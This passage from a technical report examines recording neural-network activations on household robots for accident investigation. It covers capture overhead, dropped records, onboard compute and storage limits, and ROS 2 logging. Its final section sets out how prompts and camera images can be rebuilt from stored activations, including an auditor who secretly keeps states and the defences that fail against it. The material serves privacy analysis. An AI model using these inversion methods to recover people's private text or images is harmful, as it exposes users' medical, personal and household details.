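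This step could introduce errors into an audit, because DMI-Lib matches data and labels by order alone. If one block went missing unnoticed, every later block would get its neighbour's label, and the file might list layer 20's activation under an adjacent layer. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a simple safeguard in a system for blocking harmful chatbot answers. The GPU writes the number of the current step next to each captured activation, and the system compares it with the number it expected.

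Finally, the records go to storage. Goodfire's writer compresses them and saves them to disk in batches, because the model, the link and the disk all run at different speeds. DMI-Lib sends them to a database.

### What asynchronous capture costs

With seven hooks per layer, DMI-Lib's overhead on the H100 was 0.4–6.8%, averaging 3.6% across the same three models. In live serving with vLLM, the overhead averaged about 6% under moderate load. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time per token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. DMI-Lib also used little memory. With a 2 GB buffer, Qwen3-14B could handle a batch of 116 requests instead of 124.

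Yu and colleagues also timed single steps of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a batch of 64 requests, running DMI-Lib with and without its GPU buffer.

| Method | Overhead in prefill | Overhead in decode |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |
| Hugging Face's built-in option | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| DMI-Lib without the GPU buffer | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |

Hugging Face's built-in option barely disturbs the computation but copies synchronously. It does badly in the prefill, where 128 tokens per request produce a lot of data, and fairly well in the decode, which processes one token per request at a time. DMI-Lib without its buffer does fairly well in the prefill and badly in the decode, where about 95% of its extra time went on computation rather than transfer because it could no longer use CUDA graphs. PyTorch hooks copy synchronously and also slow the computation.

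In their main tests, Yu and colleagues kept the database in the computer's working memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. A record meant for use after an accident is safer on disk, but writing it there takes longer. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, a run took 384.1 seconds without a database, 389.1 with one in memory and 402.7 with one on disk. The disk version was about 5% slower than running without a database, a modest slowdown for a record that survives a restart.

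Differences of a percent or two in any of these tests may mean little. Blum and colleagues found that one model ran slightly faster with some of their recording and steering programs installed than without them. They traced the speedup to a change in how the data happened to line up in memory.

vLLM now has a recorder of its own. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it borrows from speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model guesses the next tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models need the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a way to deliver them. The new feature adds a dummy draft model that guesses nothing. It puts the hidden states into its own KV cache, and an existing mechanism for exporting caches saves them to disk.

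The first version of vLLM's recorder made the engine wait for each write. The current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, lists eight background threads for writing, but users must turn off the splitting of long prompts. The recorder Schmitt-Ulms describes saves only the prompt's hidden states, which is a more serious limit for an auditor. If OpenVLA ran on this system, the file would cover the image patches and the instruction but omit the later passes, including the one that produced the gripper command.

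The DMI team has published a comparison with this feature, which is a developer's benchmark of its own product. It used Qwen3-4B on one A100, an older data-centre GPU, and measured only the prefill, without the cost of permanent storage. DMI reports these losses of throughput:

| Requests per batch | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMI | 14.0% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| vLLM's built-in extraction | 20.4% | 34.9% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 41.7% |

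DMI also captured about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's feature. DMI's paper, *Beyond Hidden States*, reports that DMI's hooks fired roughly 438 times per forward pass, while vLLM's feature saved 37 hidden-state tensors per request.

The team's headline result, an overhead 15 to 17 times lower, comes from the two largest batches. A robot running its own policy has a batch of one, where DMI's advantage is smaller, with an overhead of 14.0% against 20.4%. That 14.0% is also well above the figures in the team's paper. An engineer planning a recorder for a single robot should probably start from the batch-of-one figures.

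Independent tests would help, because developers in this field have mostly measured their own tools. *vLLM-Lens* reports that its tool was 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens and about 20% slower than plain vLLM when recording one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model. The paper is unusually open about the limits of this comparison. It warns that the tool was tuned on the same computers used for the test, and reports that an unreleased version of NNsight matched it on one GPU.

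All of these measurements come from language models. According to its repository, DMI is a research preview that supports the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families, with support for models that accept images still to come. Installing it on OpenVLA today would require further work.

### When the data outrun the link

Asynchronous capture hides the transfer behind the computation, but only if the transfer can keep up. Let p be the rate at which the hooks produce data while the model runs at full speed, e the rate at which the system can take data away, and B the size of the buffer. If p is smaller than e, the buffer never fills for long. If p is larger, the buffer fills after

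time until full = B / (p − e)

For instance, a 2 GB buffer that receives 40 GB a second and sends out 20 fills in a tenth of a second. After that, a system that keeps all the data can run the model only as fast as the data leave the buffer. If the model produces data at rate p at full speed and the data leave at rate e, the work then takes p/e times as long, an overhead of p/e − 1. A larger buffer only delays the slowdown.

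Yu and colleagues caused such an overload by running only prefill, the phase that produces data fastest. A small set of hooks stayed within the link's capacity and added 12.9–31.6% overhead. With all 325 hooks, including the full attention weights, the overhead was 575–726%, and larger buffers only delayed the slowdown. By the formula, an overhead of 700% would mean that the hooks could produce data about eight times as fast as the system could remove it. PyTorch hooks reached 807% in the same test, so a sophisticated recorder has little advantage over a crude one at this load.

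The disk can also be the bottleneck. If it is too slow, data pile up in the CPU's memory, then in pinned memory, and finally in the ring on the GPU, until the model has to wait. The stove robot's residual stream and attention weights come to about 1.2 GB a second, far below what a desktop graphics card's connection can carry, so the robot's disk would probably reach its limit first.

Engineers can reduce the load by selecting fewer hooks before the model starts. DMI-Lib leaves unselected hooks out of the graph, so they add no overhead. Yu and colleagues kept its overhead between 0.4% and 16.9% by varying the selection, compared with 27.6% to 300.2% for PyTorch hooks.

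Another way to reduce copying is to process activations on the GPU and export only the results. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 small classifiers alongside Gemma-2-9B in vLLM and retained 97–98% of the model's throughput, with less than 1 KB of extra state per request. The engine still overwrites the activations, so an investigator would have only the outputs of classifiers chosen in advance.

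If the selected hooks still produce too much data, DMI-Lib by default saves everything and makes the model wait while the buffer drains. Its best-effort policy instead drops the records of some requests so that the model can continue. This policy can drop the newest requests' records first, because older requests should soon be complete, or protect requests that match a pattern, such as a list of IDs. Before each pass, the CPU lists the requests to keep, and the copying kernel skips the others. In one overloaded test, the best-effort policy cut the overhead from 692% to 55.8%.

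### What dropped records do to an audit

For a robot, both policies can damage the evidence. If the model waits for the recorder, the command to close the gripper arrives late, after the arm has moved on or the pan has shifted. The record is complete, but the delay caused by recording may have contributed to the accident.

If the recorder drops data instead, the losses occur when the system is busiest. On a server that controls many robots, that could be early evening, when people are cooking and the kitchens are crowded. Researchers who later compared failed grasps with successful ones would be using a sample that underrepresented those hours.

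Dropping the newest requests first could be a particularly bad choice, because it would tend to discard the activations that show where the network located the handle. Each control step would reach the server as a new request, and the buffer is most likely to overflow during that request's prefill, which produces nearly all of the step's data, including everything computed from the camera image. Protecting chosen requests is safer if the operator can tell in advance which ones will matter. For example, the operator might protect requests from every robot that has a person within reach.

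A missing record does less harm if the log shows that it is missing. If the log doesn't show the "gripper near handle" feature when the gripper closed, an investigator might conclude that the robot closed it too early, when the recorder had actually dropped the layer containing that feature. The investigator can reach Nian and colleagues' third possible verdict, that the evidence is insufficient, only if they know about the gap.

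*Language Model Security Modules* describes a system that marks such gaps. For each request, the system lists the observations that should take place and checks whether each one arrived. It labels the request as completed, as failed, or as having ended before a planned check. The researchers disabled recording for 384 requests and removed a single observation from each of another 32, and the system marked all 416 as failed. FlashInspect has a simpler check that marks the output as incomplete if its buffer for attention weights overflows. Before each pass, DMI-Lib already produces a list of the requests to keep, and saving that list with the data would take very little space.

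The chatbot system withholds its answer if an observation is missing. A robot can't always follow this rule, since stopping halfway through a lift may be more dangerous than finishing with an incomplete log.

### Hooks that change the model's numbers

A recorder can also change what the model computes. Most models store activations as 2-byte numbers with only two or three significant digits, but a fused kernel may keep 4-byte precision for values passed between its operations. A hook between two of those operations forces the GPU to write the value to memory in the 2-byte format, so the next operation uses a rounded value.

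Yu and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM. Most hook positions left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on the queries and keys changed it slightly when the model used 2-byte numbers, but not with 4-byte numbers. This is inconvenient for auditors, who must save the queries and keys to reconstruct the attention weights that FlashAttention discards.

Hooks are only one source of such differences. In *Language Model Security Modules*, splitting a long prompt into pieces also shifted the measured values, much as switching to different GPU kernels would. Changes this small rarely affect what a model does. But OpenVLA uses its scores to choose a single gripper token, and if "close" and "stay open" score almost the same, a rounding error can change which one it chooses.

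A manufacturer can deal with this by installing the hooks before testing the robot and leaving them in place when it ships. If technicians add the hooks only after the robot has dropped a pan, they will be examining a slightly different program from the one that was running at the time.

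## Limits on recording aboard a robot

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of full activation logging on a working robot, so engineers have to estimate the overhead from server tests, the robot's timing and hardware, and roboticists' existing logging tools. By that estimate, a current robot computer has enough memory bandwidth to copy its activations but little time to interrupt the model, and the logs would fill its drive within an hour.

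### One request and a deadline

A server spreads the time a recorder takes over many users' requests, while a robot usually runs one request at a time. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports that the model π0.5 takes 127 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor for a single request and 267 milliseconds for a batch of 20. If a recorder stopped the processor for 10 milliseconds per run, the single request would take 8% longer and the batch 4% longer.

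Commands must also reach a robot's arm on time. If the next one comes late, the arm either keeps following an old command or stops. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) warn in *VLA-FAIL* that added delay can itself disturb the movement and put the robot in situations unlike its training data.

Power and cooling limit how fast an onboard computer can be. The Thor draws at most 130 watts, while an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, is rated at 575 watts and has more than six times the memory bandwidth. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates that a policy that needs at least 108 milliseconds on the desktop card needs at least 340 on the Thor. A recorder that passes its tests on a desktop may therefore fail on the robot. The recorder would also draw power and produce heat, but how much is unknown.

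### A time budget for one step

Suppose the robot at the stove runs π0.5 on a Thor and has to respond to a new image five times a second, which leaves 200 milliseconds per step. Xu and colleagues measured 157 milliseconds for one call to a compiled version of π0.5. Preparing the images takes about 3 of those, judging by their breakdown of the uncompiled version. The camera and controller times below are assumptions, and the overhead applies only to the model.

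| Stage | No recording | 5% overhead | 50% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing and reading out the image (assumed) | 15 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| Preparing the image | 3 ms | 3 ms | 3 ms |
| Running the model | 154 ms | 162 ms | 231 ms |
| Controller and motors (assumed) | 10 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Total | 182 ms | 190 ms | 259 ms |

With a 5% overhead, the robot meets its deadline with 10 milliseconds to spare. With 50%, it misses the deadline at every step and completes fewer than four steps a second. During the extra 77 milliseconds, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels about 2 centimetres, which is close to how far the gripper was from the handle when it missed.

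The most comparable server measurement is the 14% slowdown that DMI's developers reported for a batch of one. If this robot slowed by the same percentage, the step would take about 204 milliseconds and just miss the deadline. This estimate is rough because the DMI test used a language model on a data-centre GPU and measured only the prefill.

Five responses a second is a modest target. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues treat ten as acceptable, and the *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) calls ten the minimum for closed-loop control, in which the robot keeps correcting its movement from new images. Xu and colleagues made π0.5 fast enough for that by using 4-bit weights and FlashRT, a specialised inference engine. This cut the time per call to 44 milliseconds, for a slightly smaller job of ten actions and two images. With the same assumptions for the other stages, a step would take 69 milliseconds,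 or about 90 with a 50% overhead on the call, which is within the 100 milliseconds available at ten responses a second.

But much of that speed comes from fused kernels and CUDA graphs, which ordinary hooks break up or skip. Plain PyTorch needs 318 milliseconds for the same job. A recorder that forced the robot back to plain PyTorch would make the model seven times slower even before it copied any data. *EagleVLA* (2026) describes a similar conflict. Its developers more than halved the robot's reaction time on the Thor by running the refinement steps without a break and keeping intermediate results on the GPU, but a recorder has to copy those results out.

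Robots that execute long chunks of actions can tolerate more delay from recording. A chunk of 50 actions lasts 2.5 seconds at 20 actions a second. The slowest version of π0.5 that Xu and colleagues tested took 405 milliseconds, which a 50% overhead would raise to about 608. The arm would never run out of actions, provided the robot computed the next chunk while executing the current one. However, each new chunk would be based on an image about 200 milliseconds older than without recording.

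Average times can hide missed deadlines. Some models write more tokens for some scenes than for others, and Xu and colleagues found that one such model's time varied by 122% across 24 frames of a single task. The rest of the robot's software can cause delays too. In *ros2_tracing*, Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais (2022) examined a simulated self-driving program with a routine that was supposed to run every 100 milliseconds. One interval lasted 107.8 milliseconds because the routine's thread had waited 9.9 milliseconds for a free CPU. A recorder's threads could cause the same kind of delay, so a manufacturer testing a recorder should look at the slowest steps.

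### Memory that both processors share

In a server, activations have to cross a link from the GPU's memory to the CPU's. On the Thor, the CPU and GPU share the same memory, so software can avoid duplicate buffers and transfers, as NVIDIA's programming guide *CUDA for Tegra* (2026) points out. The top module has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 273 GB a second, according to Maheshwari (2025) in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*.

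The recorder still has to copy each activation, because the engine will reuse the memory that holds it. For π0, the residual stream comes to about 77 MB per call. Copying it requires reading and writing 77 MB, and saving the copy to a drive requires reading it again. Together, these transfers would take about 0.8 milliseconds at the memory's full rated speed. Real programs rarely reach that speed, but even twice that time would be less than 4% of a 44-millisecond call.

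The disadvantage of shared memory is that sorting and compressing old records on the Thor's CPU takes bandwidth from the model, whereas a server's CPU can do this work without slowing the GPU's memory. Xu and colleagues found that memory bandwidth limits the speed of the steps in which π0.5 refines its actions, and that the largest operations in those steps already read the weights at three quarters of the peak rate. The recorder's buffer also has to fit in the same 128 GB as the model, the camera images and the operating system, or in 64 GB on the smaller Thor module.

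Software written for a server may also need changes. DMI-Lib relies on pinned memory, which the GPU in these robot computers doesn't cache. The Thor can instead let each processor access the other's cached data, but NVIDIA warns that this has drawbacks and advises programmers to test both approaches.

The CPU may be the tightest bottleneck. Asynchronous capture keeps the GPU running by having the CPU label and store the data, but on a well-optimised robot the CPU may already be slowing the model down. Xu and colleagues cut the time for a call to GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's policy for humanoids, from 119 to 46 milliseconds. CPU work on the images and instruction then took up 39% of the call, more than any other stage. A third of that CPU time went to waking idle threads. The CPU in the AMD computer they also tested did the rest of the work five times as fast.

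### The drive and the radio link

The Thor developer kit comes with a 1 TB solid-state drive. OpenVLA's residual stream, at 1.3 TB an hour, would fill it in about 45 minutes.

The robot could overwrite old recordings, but flash memory wears out because each cell survives only a limited number of erasures. Manufacturers rate a drive's endurance by the total amount of data that can be written to it, commonly 600 TB for a 1 TB consumer drive. A robot that worked four hours a day and saved its full residual stream would reach that limit in less than four months. If it saved only one layer at all positions, it would reach the limit in about ten years. These estimates use the rating alone, and a drive can fail sooner or last longer.

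Uploading the data instead depends on a radio link, which a household robot can lose when it goes behind a refrigerator or into a cellar. The robot therefore needs enough local storage to hold the data it records while disconnected.

Some manufacturers will avoid the problem by running the policy on a server. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues calculate that even a consumer graphics card reached over WiFi would return results sooner than a Thor on the robot. The server could record the activations without using the robot's storage or battery. But the joint readings and original images would remain on the robot, so an investigator would have to match two logs timed by different clocks. If the connection failed as the gripper approached the handle, the server's log would end there, and the investigator would have to rely on the robot's log to learn what the robot did next.

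### The saved image and the model's input

A robot's model receives a tensor, an array of numbers that the robot's software makes from an image. The robot's log usually contains images, which an investigator might mistake for the model's input. The saved image can differ from the tensor for several reasons.

The first difference can arise in the camera. Automatic exposure sets the shutter time and amplification from the brightness of earlier frames. If the arm moves out of the shadow of a cooker hood, a few frames may be too bright to show the edge of a steel handle. A long exposure in poor light also blurs movement. At 25 centimetres a second, the gripper moves almost 4 millimetres during a 15-millisecond exposure. Investigators can allow for both effects if the log includes the exposure time and amplification of each frame.

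The software then typically crops or shrinks the image and rescales its values, while the recorder may save the original as compressed video. The farm robot in *The Rosario Dataset v2* (2025) stored its other sensor data in ordinary log files but compressed the images because they took up so much space. The Thor has dedicated hardware that can compress up to six 4K video streams at 60 frames a second. However, compression discards detail, so decompressing the video and shrinking it again won't reproduce the exact tensor. Saving the tensor as well would take 151 KB per image for OpenVLA.

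A policy may also have more image slots than the robot has cameras. In tests by Xu and colleagues, π0.5 had three image slots but received only two images, so one slot was empty. If a wrist camera failed at the stove, the video files alone might not show whether the model received a blank image, an old one or none.

Sensors also run at different rates. On the farm robot, the satellite receiver delivered 5 readings a second, the wheel sensors 10, the camera 15 and the motion sensor 200. A program that combines such data often stores the latest message from each sensor and uses whatever messages it has stored when it runs. The self-driving program that Bédard and colleagues examined did this with six sources, and the timing of its inputs and outputs gradually drifted apart.

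In policies where a slow model passes its internal states to a fast one, the two models run at different rates. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues calculate that a Thor could run the fast model about 28 times a second while running the slow one five times, so each set of states would serve five or six rounds of actions. An investigator would need the images used by both models, because when the gripper closed, the fast model could be using a new image and the slow one an image more than 200 milliseconds old.

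Timestamps help only if their meaning is clear. A timestamp may show when the exposure began, when the image reached the computer or when the recorder wrote it to disk, and the camera's clock may differ from the computer's. At 30 frames a second, an error of one frame is 33 milliseconds, during which the gripper moves 8 millimetres. It is safer to number each image at the camera and attach that number to every activation and command computed from it.

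### What robot logging tools cost

Many robots use ROS 2, an open-source framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages on named topics. One node might publish camera images and another might run the policy. Tracing tools record when a node sends or handles a message, while bag recorders save the messages themselves to a file called a bag.

Tracing adds very little delay. Bédard and colleagues sent messages of 1 to 256 KiB between two nodes, at 100 to 2,000 messages a second, and ran each combination for an hour with and without tracing. With every trace point switched on, a message took 0.0033 milliseconds longer on average. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (2022) tested a more realistic chain of nodes that took about 260 milliseconds from start to finish and ran ten times a second. The added delay was within a factor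 of ten of the 0.01 to 0.02 milliseconds that earlier results had implied, so it was under 0.1% of the total. The investigator could learn from such a trace which image arrived before the gripper command, but not what the image contained.

Saving the messages costs more, because a bag recorder subscribes to each topic and receives its own copy of everything. If messages of size s go out f times a second to n subscribers, the network carries

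traffic = n × s × f

and the recorder adds another s × f. Suppose a robot has two cameras that each send uncompressed colour and depth images to a second onboard computer. At 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, they produce about 740 megabits a second, which fits on a 1-gigabit cable. With a recorder on the second computer as well, the total would be almost 1.5 gigabits.

When the link is nearly full, the recorder's copies can displace the robot's own messages. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *ros2probe* that existing tools caused the intended subscriber to lose 38.5% of its messages under these conditions. If that subscriber is the policy, it misses images because of the recording.

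Even when the robot keeps working normally, the bag may not match what the policy received. Messages are sent separately to the recorder and the policy, so each can lose different ones. The bag could contain a clear image of the handle that never reached the policy, or lack the image the policy used to compute the command to close.

Yu, Choi and colleagues built a tool that avoids both problems by reading the network packets meant for the real subscriber instead of subscribing itself. In their tests, it displaced no messages and used up to 7 times less CPU time and up to 28 times less memory than existing tools. It works only if the packets cross a network interface it can monitor.

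None of these tools records activations by default, because activations normally stay inside the program that runs the policy. A developer could publish them as messages, but the messages would be extremely large. The largest message Bédard and colleagues tested was 256 KiB, the size of OpenVLA's residual stream for one token, and a control step has about 280 tokens. The published overheads for ROS tools therefore can't be applied to activation logging.

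Recording competes with a robot's other work even when no activations are logged. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) describes software for a driverless race car that can split its data sources among several threads to save everything without overloading the CPU. In *Learning in Orbit* (2026), engineers preparing an experiment on a spacecraft found that compressing a 5 GB bag file to 4 GB delayed its closing by about ten minutes. They also saw a risk that the recorder would leave its database unfinished, making the data hard to recover. They instead compressed the files after recording, before sending them to Earth. A household robot has even more reason to postpone compression, since an accident may cut its power at any moment.

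### Keeping the last seconds

A robot can avoid most of the storage problem by keeping recent data in a ring buffer in memory, where new data overwrite the oldest. When something goes wrong, a trigger makes the recorder stop overwriting and save the buffer to the drive, perhaps with a few more seconds of data. The trigger might be a hard knock to the arm, a press of the stop button or a sudden loss of weight in the gripper.

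This would work well for the falling pan. The gripper would lose the pan's weight a second or two after the faulty grasp, so a 30-second buffer would still contain the approach to the handle. OpenVLA's full residual stream for that period is 11 GB, which fits easily into the Thor's memory. Ten triggers a day would write only 110 GB to the robot's drive, as much as continuous recording produces in five minutes of work.

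A loss of power erases the buffer if the robot hasn't saved it yet. At an assumed writing speed of 2 GB a second, saving 11 GB takes more than five seconds. An emergency switch should therefore cut power to the motors but leave the computer running. Otherwise, the owner could destroy the evidence by pressing the switch.

A short buffer fails when the mistake comes long before its consequences. If the robot puts a tea towel beside a hot burner and the towel catches fire 20 minutes later, the smoke triggers the recorder to save only the last 30 seconds, when the robot was washing a cup. The recording of the robot placing the towel has already been overwritten.

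Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, describe a more gradual version of the problem, in which small deviations can add up over a long task and only later become impossible to correct. The simulated household tasks in their study took 8,557 steps on average. At 30 steps a second, a task of that length would last almost five minutes, and recording the residual stream at 367 MB a second would take 105 GB, most of the Thor's memory.

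A program that detects trouble early could trigger the recorder sooner. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict task failure from images and planned actions. They scored it by averaging the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag. It scored 0.94 on tabletop tasks of about 250 steps but only 0.78 on the household tasks, where early warning would matter most.

Engineers can also have the robot keep some data longer than the rest, such as the full residual stream for 30 seconds and a single layer for 20 minutes. At 11 MB a second, the single layer would take up about 14 GB. The buffer would still hold that layer's activations from when the robot put down the towel, but an investigator could learn from them only if the layer represented the burner as hot.

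## What stored activations reveal about people

A 20-minute buffer of activations holds only numbers, but those numbers may still reveal what the model read or saw. Researchers who had a language model's weights and hidden states have recovered prompts word for word, so a manufacturer would be wrong to treat activations from text as anonymous technical data. Others have rebuilt recognisable images from the activations of models that take pictures as input. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a robot policy.

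### Why different prompts leave different states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that two different prompts practically never end in the same state, even though a transformer's normalisation steps discard the scale of a vector and its attention blends many values into one.

Take two different token sequences, s and s′, and a trained model with weights θ. Let r(s; θ) be the vector at the last position after the final layer. The theorem states that, with probability one,

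if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Mathematicians call a function injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem assumes a model in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length. Training must start with weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and run for a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly near any point. The usual parts of a language model meet this condition, but a function with a sharp corner does not.

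The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The function h is also real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that makes h larger than zero. For prompts that differ in their last token, they set the weights so that the last state is just that token's embedding plus its position. For prompts that share a last token but differ earlier, they make one attention head carry the first differing token to the end.

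Random starting weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. Training doesn't move them there either, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into such a set.

Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for example by giving two words the same embedding. The theorem also assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so the experiments matter as much as the proof. The team compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tested. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision.

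### Recovering a prompt token by token

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits a given state but gives no method for finding it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, finds the prompt when it has the states at every position of one layer. In their example, the vocabulary contains only "a", "b" and "c", and the secret prompt is "a b". The attacker runs the model on each of the three tokens and compares the resulting states with the saved state at position 1, and only "a" matches. The attacker then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" against the saved state at position 2, and only "a b" matches.

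This works because the state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, the search takes at most T × |V| tries. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million tries, compared with about 10^94 for guessing whole prompts. SIPIT also uses gradients to try likely tokens first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of that length exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

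SIPIT still succeeds when the saved states contain errors, as long as the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce. It also recovered every token of 10-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights.

SIPIT needs the model's weights as well as the saved states. It could not recover the prompt from a log of one vector per control step, the smallest option for the robot at the stove. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the final vector alone identifies the prompt, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that vector to future work.

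Even with a full log from OpenVLA, the published version of SIPIT would fail at the first image patch. It identifies each word by searching a finite list, but the projector can turn an image patch into any of a practically unlimited number of vectors. The image comes before the instruction in OpenVLA's input, so SIPIT would never reach "put the pan in the sink". π0 doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because its image and instruction tokens attend to one another in both directions.

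*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reconstructs prompts from the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small. At each position, the method adjusts an artificial input vector until the model produces the saved state, then looks for the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly when it considered 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps. Even then, it was slower and less accurate than SIPIT.

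Most of the method's errors were in common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas. The embeddings of common words lie so close together that a small error leads to the wrong word. The method almost always recovered names, technical terms and digits, because their embeddings lie further apart. A patient has very little privacy if a reconstruction loses a few articles but keeps their name and phone number. The attacker can also detect a wrong reconstruction by feeding the recovered tokens back into the model and checking whether they reproduce the saved states.

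### An auditor who keeps a copy

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that could easily happen in accident investigation. A company lets an outside auditor inspect a model's internal states for safety. The auditor does the job as agreed but secretly saves the states and later tries to recover what users wrote from them.

In one of the two cases Dong and colleagues considered, the white-box case, the auditor also has the model's weights. The attack runs artificial input vectors through the model, adjusts them until they produce the saved states, then picks the closest real tokens. This becomes unstable in deep layers, so the researchers restricted the search to combinations of about 4,000 basic directions, instead of choosing among more than 120,000 tokens at every position.

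This attack recovered a medical question of 4,112 tokens from the states at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3, with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. Many errors kept much of the meaning, as when "friend" became "boyfriend" in another message.

Prompts were harder to recover from deeper layers. On short prompts to Llama 2, the attacks recovered 53% of prompts exactly from layer 2, 27% from layer 24 and 4% from the last layer. But even from the last layer, they recovered more than half of the words, with an F1 of 56. *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) had already reached an F1 of 66 on layer 30 of Llama 2 by training a second model to turn activations from deep layers back into input embeddings.

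In the black-box case, the auditor doesn't have the weights but can send text to the model and see the resulting states. Dong and colleagues used about 9,500 general prompts to train a model to translate states into text. It reached an F1 of about 89 on messages about mental health. It did badly on programming questions, which were unlike its training data, and sometimes left out whole sentences.

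The team tested four defences against the black-box attack. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 0.25, to measure how much the defences damaged the model.

| Defence | MMLU score | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | F1 of 88.8 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 0.65 | F1 of 88.8 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 0.62 | F1 of 88.6 |
| Dropout: deleting at least 70% of the numbers | about 0.25 | Similarity in meaning still above 70 out of 100 |
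| Moderate noise on the input embeddings | below 0.4 | Almost unaffected |
| Heavy noise on the input embeddings | about 0.25 | Attack fails |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5,000 | slightly lower | Almost unaffected |

Differential privacy adds random noise so that changing the input can alter the probability of any released result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε at 5,000, that guarantee is meaningless. Dong and colleagues found that stronger noise ruined the model before it stopped the attack. The white-box attack, by contrast, recovered nothing meaningful even at the weakest noise they tried.

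These losses don't transfer directly to a recorder. In the tests, the later layers had to compute with the damaged states, but a recorder on a robot could add noise only to the saved copy, leaving the gripper's movement unchanged. The noise would instead make the investigator's work harder, because a probe would have to find the handle's position in noisy data. Dong and colleagues' MMLU scores don't measure how much noise a probe could tolerate.

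### Rebuilding what the camera saw

Instructions to a household robot are often harmless, but its cameras record unpaid bills, medicine bottles, children and guests. Attacks that recover text from activations don't show that anyone could recover these images, because images are continuous and pass through a vision encoder first.

In *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked four models that read both images and text: Gemma 3, Phi 4 Multimodal, Qwen 2.5 VL and Llama 4 Scout. The attacker in their tests had no access to the full weights but could submit images and collect the resulting hidden states. Anyone who bought the same model of robot and could read its log might be able to collect similar pairs of images and hidden states at home.

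The researchers first covered one patch of an image and checked which states changed. The biggest change was at the position of that patch, so each position holds mostly local information. Their first attack therefore rebuilds the image patch by patch and then smooths the result. It recovered fine detail from early layers but did worse in deeper layers, where information from each patch spreads to other positions. A second attack uses the states to guide an image generator. It produced images with the right general content from every layer, but often with the wrong shapes or arrangement.

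The number of image tokens mattered most. When Luo and colleagues enlarged the same small images so that Qwen 2.5 VL divided them into 324 tokens instead of 4, the average pixel error on faces fell by almost half. The first attack worked best on Gemma 3 and Phi 4, which each use 256 image tokens, as does OpenVLA. OpenVLA could therefore be similarly vulnerable, although its training on robot movements may have changed how much visual detail it keeps.

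All the rebuilt images were 64 by 64 pixels. An image that size might show a person standing by the stove, but probably not the label on a medicine bottle. Quality also fell when the attacker had trained on very different pictures.

In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) put five-character codes in small text on pages and tried to read them from the image tokens of several models. Two of the models, Gemma4 and Fuyu, have no vision encoder and pass image patches almost directly into the language model. The attack read 21 of 24 codes from Gemma4 and 22 of 24 from Fuyu. It could usually locate the codes in the tokens of three models with vision encoders, but it never read one.

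This fits the results of Luo and colleagues, since a picture can be recognisable without being sharp enough to read. It is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues trained their attack on at most 192 pages, and someone with many thousands of pictures of kitchens might do better.

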